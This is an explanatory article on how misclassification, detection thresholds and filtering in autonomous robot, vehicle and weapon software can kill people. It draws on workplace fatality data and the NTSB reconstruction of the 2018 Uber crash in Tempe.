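# Autonomous robots and lethal software errors: how misclassification and automated filtering can kill people, and what prevents it

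## What autonomous robots are and how software errors turn into injuries

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses the readings to compute what to do next, and acts without a person directing each step. The word "robot" has no settled meaning. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety, defines it broadly in *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024) to cover all "machines or automated technologies that can perform a series of actions", from driverless cars to surgical equipment. Many of these machines need no information about their surroundings. A welding arm in a cage, for example, repeats its programmed path whether or not anyone stands in the way. But a driverless forklift or a weapon that selects its own targets moves according to how its software interprets the surroundings, and that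 interpretation can be wrong.

An autonomous robot runs a series of filters between its sensors and its motors. These are software steps that keep some readings, objects or people for action and discard the rest. The robot needs them because a camera or laser scanner produces far more data than any machine can act on, and much of it is dust, glare and reflection. A filter can kill someone by marking a harmless person as a target, so that a weapon fires at them, or by removing a real person from the data the robot acts on, so that a vehicle drives on as though the path were empty.

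### From sensor to movement

According to *Survey on embodied AI for industry*, a review of industrial robots, a machine that shares space with workers has to perceive them through several kinds of sensor, predict their motion, and then slow down, replan its route or stop. A driverless forklift carrying pallets through a warehouse, for example, has to do this when a worker is crouching in the aisle ahead.

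The forklift's sensor is a laser scanner mounted near the floor. It sends out pulses of light, times the reflections and returns a set of distances many times a second. Errors can begin at the sensor, before any software interprets the distances. Dirt may cover the lens, or the worker's dark clothing may reflect too little light.

In the next step, detection, the software groups neighbouring points into clusters and scores each one on how likely it is to be a solid object. It keeps the high-scoring clusters and drops the rest as noise. A crouching worker half hidden by a rack may return only a handful of points, which the software may then drop.

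Classification labels each surviving cluster as a person, a pallet, a wall or another forklift. Later rules depend on this label. They may let the forklift pass close to a pallet at full speed but require it to slow down for a person. If engineers trained the software mostly on people standing and walking, it may label the crouching worker a pallet.

Tracking links the detections in one scan to those in the next to estimate each object's speed and direction. If the worker disappears behind the rack for a second, the software may delete the track and start a new one when the worker reappears. It then has no history from which to estimate the worker's speed.

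At the decision step, planning software predicts where each tracked object will be and compares that with the forklift's route. The prediction can be wrong even when the label and the track are right, for example if the software doesn't predict that the worker will stand up and step backwards into the aisle. In the last step, the software sends commands to the motors and brakes, and a delay here is dangerous. If the forklift is moving at two metres per second, a correct decision to brake that arrives half a second late lets it travel another metre before it starts braking.

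Later steps can rarely recover information that an earlier step discarded. If the detection software filters out a worker, the system has no label, track or predicted position for that person, so the planner may work perfectly and still treat the aisle as empty.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A false negative occurs when the software fails to report something that is there, such as the crouching worker. A false positive occurs when it reports something that is not there, such as an obstacle that turns out to be a reflection. Engineers choose the threshold, which is the score above which the software treats a detection as real and acts on it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The number of false negatives added for each false positive avoided depends partly on how common the object being detected is.

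Whether a false positive or a false negative is more dangerous depends on what the machine does after a detection. The forklift stops when it detects a person, so a false positive usually delays it by a few seconds, while a false negative can kill someone. For a weapon that fires on fighters, false positives are more dangerous, because it may shoot a farmer whose hoe it classified as a rifle. A false negative can still kill if the software misses a child standing next to a real target. A civilian whom the software labels a fighter is a false positive when the target class is fighters and a false negative when it is civilians, so a claim that a system has few false positives means little unless we know what the system was meant to detect.

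### Misclassification and other kinds of failure

In a classification error, the program runs as its engineers wrote it but misidentifies something in its surroundings. Someone who reads the code afterwards may find no defect. A coding fault is a mistake in the program itself, such as when one routine gives a distance in feet and another treats it as metres. In a mechanical failure, a physical part such as the brake fails, though the software may have worked correctly.

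Specification errors are harder to spot. The machine follows its instructions, but the instructions are wrong or incomplete. Suppose the forklift is programmed to resume its route once the path ahead has been clear for five seconds. A worker reaches under the raised forks to pull out a scrap of plastic, and the forklift moves because the path ahead is clear. A better classifier would not help this worker, because the rule does not cover the space under the forks.

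Real accidents are not always this easy to classify. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, summarises several that NIOSH and its state partners investigated. In one, somebody or something accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker. If the sensor was working, its reading was correct, and the fault lay in treating any interruption of the light as a signal to move. In another, an injection moulding machine began its automatic cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. That also looks like a specification error, since the machine cycled on schedule and its instructions did not require the robot to be clear of people first. Layne instead stresses that in each case the robot still had power, and nobody had shut it down and locked it out before the worker came within reach.

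### Degrees of autonomy

How far a classification error gets through the process depends on where a person is involved. The US Department of Defense published a scale of human involvement in the glossary of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on autonomous weapons.

| Category | The directive's definition, in short | What happens to a wrong label |
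|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated platform | An operator who is not on board actively controls it | The operator judges the sensor images and may misread them |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | It engages only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected | It reaches an operator, who may accept it |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | It selects and engages targets itself; operators can step in and stop it | It leads to an attack unless an operator notices in time |
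| Autonomous weapon system | It "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | It can lead to an attack with no further human check |

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on target selection, which the directive defines as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement, meaning attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends against one chosen formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, although the two could carry the same seeker and software. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and hardly at all on the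 weapon's sophistication. The primer also gives the common shorthand of a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones.

The shorthand can mislead. The primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, while the directive's glossary classifies supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. The glossary's classification reflects the danger better, because a supervised weapon can fire without anyone's consent and its operator can only stop it.

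The directive also lets software in semi-autonomous weapons find, track and identify potential targets, prioritize them and time the shot, as long as an operator chooses the target. A misclassified person can therefore appear on the operator's screen already marked as a potential target. The directive doesn't cover mines, whose pressure triggers are a very crude filter. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the secretary of defense to issue an update to the directive. There is no internationally agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats this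 lack of agreement as a critical gap.

Two more of its definitions bear on software errors. A "failure" is a loss of intended function, or an inability to perform "as intended or designed", and the listed causes include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Misclassification is not listed separately. Specification errors are hard to place under this definition, because a weapon given the wrong instructions performs as designed but not as intended. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. This definition is hard to apply when an operator approves a strike on a civilian whom the software has labelled a fighter, because the operator intended to hit that person but was wrong about who it was. The Department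 of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not to zero, while still meeting the mission's objectives.

Civilian robots roughly fit the same scale. A surgeon operates a surgical robot from a console, a driver supervises a car's steering software, and the warehouse forklift runs on its own.

### Deaths on record

Robots killed people long before they could classify anything. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) identifies the first known victim in the United States as Robert Williams, a 25-year-old who died at a Ford casting plant in 1979. Workers had judged that a parts-retrieval robot was running too slowly, and Williams climbed into a storage rack to help. The one-ton machine struck him in the head. Layne reports that it kept working for half an hour before anyone found him. In 1981 Kenji Urada died at Kawasaki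 Heavy Industries in Japan after he went to inspect a malfunctioning robot and got in its way. Schneier and Ottenheimer quote a legal scholar's claim that the robot had worked out that pushing Urada into an adjacent machine was the best way to remove a "threat", but they give no evidence that it could detect a person, let alone classify one.

The date of the first robot death depends on what one counts. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a death some years after Williams's as the first publicly documented one in the United States.

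Layne made the most careful national count of robot-related workplace deaths. He searched the descriptions in a federal census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot had played a part. He found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017, about 1.6 a year. By comparison, Korea Daily's *Workplace Deaths 2024* reports an official total of 5,070 American workplace deaths from all causes in 2024.

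Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. In 32, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the victim. Maintenance was mentioned in 24 of the descriptions. Of the 17 of these that specified the work, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. False positives can therefore be dangerous too, because a person who comes over to find out why a machine stopped may be within reach when it starts again. Layne's data cannot show how often a needless stop led to one of these deaths.

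Nineteen of the deaths occurred in the first half of the period, up to 2004, and 22 in the second. Over roughly the same years, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot probably fell, although the death and installation figures cover different territories.

Layne thinks 41 is an undercount, because he searched short descriptions for keywords and left out terms such as "manipulator". The count depends heavily on the method. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* and EHS Today both reported an earlier NIOSH tally of 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. State investigators also rely on keywords, and NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* argues for a standard classification of robot injuries so that they can find cases reliably.

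No later national death count seems to exist. NIOSH still gave 41 on its overview page after an update in October 2026. Newer studies count injuries:

- Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, one of which led to death benefits. Autonomous or automatic robots accounted for 34 claims. In one case a worker reached under an automated vehicle for its safety switch, and a wheel ran over the worker's hand.
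- *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) drew 77 accidents from federal severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022, 23 of them with mobile robots, and concluded that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs.
- *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* put the number of accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea at 369 for 2009 to 2019.

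Workplace statistics leave out most people who encounter robots elsewhere, such as patients, road users and people killed by weapons in war. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* cites an analysis of 10,624 reports to the US regulator about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013, of which 144 concerned deaths. System or software errors made up 5.0% of all the reports, but the share among the deaths may be different, and a report does not prove that the robot caused the harm. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite official estimates that implicate Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in more than 40 deaths from 2016 to 2023.

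None of these sources counts deaths from misclassification. Layne coded each death for the type of robot, its movement and any maintenance under way, but not for what the software had detected, so his data cannot be used to calculate a percentage. The descriptions suggest that the number is small. Most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and an arm on a fixed path does not classify people. Misclassification is more likely to have played a part in the deaths involving the seven mobile robots. Layne describes one such death, in which a laser-guided forklift started up again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. His summary does not establish whether the software missed the worker or the rule for restarting took no account of anyone so close.

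For traditional robots, Layne recommends guarded cells, complete power shutdown and a lock on the controls during unusual work. These measures protect people without relying on software to recognise them. Collaborative arms and mobile robots work outside cages, so people's safety depends partly on that recognition. A count that ends in 2017 includes few of these robots.

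## How a detection threshold trades missed people against false alarms

No detection threshold can separate every person from every harmless object, because their scores overlap. A worker in plain view may score 0.95 and a patch of glare 0.05, but a coat on a hook and a worker half hidden behind a rack may both score 0.4. A forklift with a threshold of 0.3 stops for both, and one with a threshold of 0.5 stops for neither.

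Signal detection theory describes this problem. Engineers developed it for radar and other electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it.

### The curve of hits against false alarms

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with a test for glaucoma that measures pressure in the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss diseased eyes that read below 30 and give false alarms for healthy eyes that read 30 or above.

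A detector's hit rate is the share of real cases that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from a very strict threshold, where both rates are near zero, to a very lenient one, where both are near 100%. In an illustration from breast screening, Swets and colleagues suppose that a more lenient threshold raises the hit rate from 80% to 95% and the false alarm rate from 20% to 50%. Doctors would find 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

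Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve. To reduce both errors, engineers need to raise the curve with a better sensor or model. The area under the curve measures its height and equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false alarm rate of 20%, that improvement would raise the hit rate from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead keep the old hit rate and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%.

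Robot perception has the same kind of curve, and catching the last few misses adds many false alarms. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor that warns when a car's laser-scanning software has missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead. When the monitor caught half of the scans with a miss, it also raised false alarms on 24% of the scans without one. Catching 90% meant a false alarm rate of 64%, and catching 99% meant a rate of more than 90%. A car that slowed down at every warning would then hardly ever drive at normal speed. Giving the monitor several consecutive scans instead of one raised the area under the curve slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704.

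A detector will miss some people at any threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested a widely used camera detector, YOLOv8x, on road scenes in various conditions. Even when they kept every detection that scored above 0.001, the software missed 11% to 18% of the objects.

### Why most alarms can be false

The ROC curve doesn't show the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is. Suppose a camera system scans 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 are armed. It flags 99% of the armed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives about 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the alarms are correct.

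Raising the hit rate to 100% would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms come from the 999,990 unarmed people. For 90% of the alarms to be right, the system could raise only about one false alarm in the whole crowd. That would require a false alarm rate of about one in 900,000, roughly 900 times lower than before.

In terms of odds, the chance that a given person is armed is about 1 to 100,000 before the scan. An alarm is 990 times as likely for an armed person as for an unarmed one (99% divided by 0.1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 100. If one person in ten carried a weapon, as might happen near a front line, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms measured there would not predict the share in a market town.

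Published accuracy figures often come from tests with unrealistic base rates. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a weapon detector trained for security cameras. Its measured precision was 94.3%, meaning that 94.3% of its detections were real weapons. But about four in five test images contained a weapon, and the paper's figures imply roughly one false detection for every 20 to 25 images. If only one image in 1,000 showed a weapon and false detections stayed as frequent, about 2% of detections would be real weapons. The full system also uses a stricter threshold and waits for several frames, which should raise that percentage, but in schools far fewer than one image in 1,000 shows a gun.

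### When to act on a detection

Whether a 1% chance of a weapon justifies acting depends on the action. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

Let p be the probability that a detection is real. Let C_FP be the cost of acting on a false positive and C_FN the cost of ignoring something real, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Ignoring the detection has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

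(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out, and it falls as misses become more costly.

If hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake whenever the probability of a person exceeds 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. If killing a civilian is 10,000 times as bad as letting a fighter go, a weapon should fire only when the probability that the target is a fighter exceeds about 99.99%. These ratios are invented, but any large ratio gives a low threshold for braking and a high one for firing. The high threshold for firing also assumes that holding fire is fairly safe. For a ship's gun facing a possible incoming missile, the threshold should be lower because missing a real missile could kill the crew.

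The same detection can justify a mild action but not a drastic one. If sending a guard to look counts as 1 unit of harm and missing an armed person counts as 1,000, the guard should go whenever the probability that the person is armed exceeds about 0.1%. The alarm from the crowd, with a probability of 1%, easily justifies sending a guard but comes nowhere near justifying a shot. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds on the same probability for actions of different severity. For example, a car could ease off the accelerator on weak evidence and brake hard on stronger evidence.

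The rule works only if p already takes the base rate into account. Swets and colleagues also give a version for raw evidence, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. If correct decisions again have no cost or benefit, it tells the system to act when the evidence is more likely to come from a real case than from a harmless one by at least this factor:

(harmless cases / real cases) × (C_FP / C_FN)

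For the guard, that is 100,000 × 1/1,000, or 100. The alarm is 990 times as likely for an armed person as for an unarmed one, more than the 100 required, so both versions send the guard.

### Who sets the costs

The mathematics does not determine C_FP and C_FN. Taylor and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who sets λ, the number of false alarms to accept in order to avoid one missed object. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + λ), which is Elkan's rule with C_FN equal to λ times C_FP.

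Even without such a setting, a detector's threshold implies how many false alarms are acceptable per avoided miss. The default threshold for YOLOv8x is 0.25. If its scores were true probabilities, that would suit someone willing to accept three false alarms per avoided miss. Engineers often choose the threshold that gives the best F-score, a standard measure that combines precision with the share of real objects found. Taylor and colleagues calculate that using the ordinary version, F1, amounts to accepting about 1.8 false alarms per avoided miss, while using F2, which gives misses more weight, amounts to accepting about 6.2.

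Few people would defend either ratio if each miss killed a pedestrian. A miss in one camera frame is much less serious, because the next frame gives the software another chance to detect the person. But an engineer who tunes a detector for the best F1 is still making a decision about other people's safety, perhaps without noticing.

Some designers fix one error rate, which decides in advance that the other will grow when conditions get worse. Many radars hold the false alarm rate constant by raising the threshold when the background is noisy, so they miss more targets in clutter. Taylor and colleagues instead fixed the share of missed objects at 20%. The threshold that achieved this on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Getting back to 20% meant accepting between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

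The manufacturer of a car or the military that fields a weapon usually sets the threshold, within any limits regulators impose. The people at risk from a false negative, such as pedestrians, rarely take part. Passengers notice needless stops and can complain, but a near miss that the software never registered leaves no record in its output. This probably leads manufacturers to set higher thresholds in commercial vehicles, although none of these studies measured this effect.

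### Waiting for several detections

Most tracking software requires several detections of the same object before it treats the object as real, so a robot does not have to act on a single frame. This requirement is usually an M-of-N rule. In *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026), for example, a radar starts a track after three detections in four consecutive scans.

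How much it helps to require three detections in a row depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose glare has a 1% chance of producing a false detection in any one frame. If the errors are independent, the chance of three false detections in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But glare from a shiny sign is still there in the next frame. If each false detection has a 90% chance of recurring in the following frame, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.8%, which is only slightly below the 1% chance for a single frame.

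In Dumitru and Spînu's surveillance system, the raw fire and smoke detector raised an alarm on 13 of 25 harmless video clips. After they added checks on size and colour and required the detection to persist, it raised an alarm on one of those clips, and it missed one of 24 real events. The same system reads number plates by taking a vote across frames. Voting corrected occasional mistakes but could not correct plates that the software misread in almost every frame, for example by reading a 5 as an S.

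Weather can make errors cluster. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence, for the perception software in driverless cars. Its formula linking single-frame errors to dangerous runs of errors can vary with conditions. Rain or snow might make the software misplace an oncoming car in frame after frame, so that it misjudges the car's speed and turns left across its path. Multiplying the single-frame error rates together would badly underestimate that risk.

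Persistence rules also create false negatives. If the software detects a half-hidden worker in half of the frames, at random, it has a one in eight chance of detecting the worker in three given frames in a row. Requiring detections in any three of four frames raises the chance to 31%, and if errors are independent, the chance of a false track is still only about four in a million. Until a track passes the test, the planner may not receive it. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a tracker that labels new tracks "tentative" and passes on only "confirmed" ones.

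Existing tracks can also vanish when a visible object's score drops below the threshold for a single frame, which *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, calls detector flicker. A simple tracker may delete the object and then require several new detections before reporting it again, so the object goes unreported for several frames instead of one. To avoid this, *Albireo* keeps recently confident detections for up to two missed frames.

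Long gaps between detections are the most dangerous. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, and further increases made no difference. Gap length had a much larger effect. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more missed frames make a crash unavoidable.

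Even when a persistence rule works perfectly, it adds delay. A scanner that runs ten times a second needs at least 0.2 seconds after the first detection to collect two more. The extra distance that the vehicle covers in that time grows with its speed:

| Vehicle | 0.2 s delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift at 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| Car at 50 km/h | 2.8 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
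| Car at 100 km/h | 5.6 m | 13.9 m | 27.8 m |

Uber had programmed a one-second delay of this kind into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

A detector can act sooner on strong evidence than on weak evidence. In *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026) describe a method that adds up evidence frame by frame and raises an alert once the total is large enough, with a proven limit on the rate of false alerts. They used it to detect when video trackers lose their target. In a vehicle, it could shorten the delay in detecting a person in plain view, but detecting a faint outline would still take time.

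### Calibration and unfamiliar conditions

The cost rule requires a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, gives the example of detections with a score of 0.8 that are correct about 80% of the time. The survey warns that calibration often breaks under distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in training or testing and those in use. The scores may then be too high or too low.

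The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that were correct. If the scores in a bin average 0.8 and 60% of its detections are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap across all bins, weighted by the number of detections in each bin.

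In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured this error for two detectors that locate objects in three dimensions, one camera-based and one laser-based. When they degraded the sensor data with ten kinds of corruption, the error rose from 8.6% to 13.0% for the camera detector and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the laser detector.

Engineers can recalibrate a detector by fitting a correction to its scores on data with known answers. The best standard correction cut the errors to 3.0% and 1.9% in normal conditions but left errors of 7.4% and 7.1% on corrupted data. Beemelmanns and colleagues developed a method that also accounts for how unfamiliar each detection is, which lowered the errors on corrupted data only slightly, to 7.2% and 6.9%. It helped more when they fitted it to driving scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the camera detector's error was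 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for the best standard correction.

A calibration error changes the trade-off that a threshold makes between missed objects and false alarms. Taylor and colleagues used ordinary driving footage to train a model that turns detector scores into probabilities, then tested it on photographs taken in fog. With λ set at 10, the threshold is 9.1%, but 17% of the fog detections that the model rated near 9.1% were real objects. A user willing to accept ten false alarms per avoided miss therefore got a threshold suited to about five, and the software discarded real objects that the user had meant to keep.

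Some detectors stay well calibrated and still miss many more people. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Two were poorly calibrated even in clear weather and got worse. Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 20% to 28% in rain, and DETR's rose from 44% to 58% at night. DETR also detected objects poorly in clear weather, so its result is weak evidence about other detectors of its type. The three YOLO models had calibration errors of about 2% or less in every condition.

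Yet the newest of these, YOLO11m, detected 55% of the people by day and only 36% at night. Its precision for people barely changed, from 75% to 74%. The calibration error did not reflect the loss because it covers only the detections the software reports, and a missed person has no score to check. The night scenes came from a different dataset, so darkness may not account for the whole drop.

An error of 2% is also too large for some of the thresholds that the cost rule can produce. A car that should brake at a probability of 0.01%, or a weapon that should hold fire below 99.99%, needs scores that are accurate to a small fraction of a percentage point near 0% or 100%. An error averaged over all scores doesn't show whether the scores at those extremes are that accurate.

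Distribution shift can lower the ROC curve as well. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested software that predicts from camera images whether a robot will stay safe. The area under its curve was 0.944 in familiar conditions, 0.774 with blurred images and 0.676 in the dark. Standard recalibration cannot repair this, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores, which recalibration leaves essentially unchanged. Some systems decline to decide when their input looks unfamiliar, but a low confidence score is a poor guide to when they should. When Yatbaz and colleagues used a detector's confidence to predict which scans contained a missed road user, the predictions were worse than chance. They think this is because misses tend to happen in crowded scenes, where the detector is usually very confident about at least one other object.

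## When software discards or mislabels a person: cars and factory robots

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 107 metres away. Its software tracked her until the collision but never labelled her a pedestrian. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's data to reconstruct what each part of the software did in those seconds.

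### How the Uber car lost Elaine Herzberg

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software combined their readings and put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted where an object would go from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's way.

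When the software changed an object's label, it treated the object as new and stopped using its earlier positions. The NTSB's timeline shows how the software classified Herzberg as she walked from left to right towards the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
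| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

After each change of label, the software had only her current position, so it predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the left lane. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path, so the planner did not try to avoid her.

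At 1.5 seconds the software again classified her as a stationary object, placed her partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room to pass.

These resets used up the time in which the car could have stopped. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, 2.5 seconds before impact, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits and had about 48 metres left. One second later, it had about 28 metres left.

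Even a correct label might not have saved Herzberg. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk, and she was not. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continuously labelled that person a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained its operators to watch for such people. The software's failure to allow for them was a specification error that made the misclassification more dangerous.

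### Why the Uber car did not brake hard

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. In any emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was also a filter, applied to the car's actions rather than its sensor data. Uber relied on the operator to take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began.

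Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Its records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. Sudden braking can cause such collisions, but so can an inattentive driver in the vehicle behind.

The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent a collision, not just to make it less severe. It was too late to prevent this one, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

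The limit on jerk probably mattered at least as much as the delay. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds. If it had started to brake at once under those limits, it would still have hit her at very roughly 30 to 35 mph. Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate, ignoring the time the brakes need to reach full force, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, and it had about 22.

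Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations in Herzberg's speed and direction. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

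Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and Volvo had a stake in the result. A test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, gives the result some independent support. Thatcham drove a standard XC90 at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

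Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also gradually removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, permitted hard braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and kept Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

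Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the Tempe car had been travelling at 45 mph. A faster car has to react to objects farther away, where the evidence is weaker, so the result is weak evidence of how many false alarms the new software would have raised at 45 mph.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

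The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it identified included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. The board does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

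A prosecutor from another Arizona county decided whether to charge Uber, because the local office had worked with the company before. In a one-page letter (Polk, 2019), she concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the corporation and gave no reasons. She also thought that the video probably misrepresented the collision, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the hour of the collision found visibility considerably better than in the car's dashboard camera footage. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

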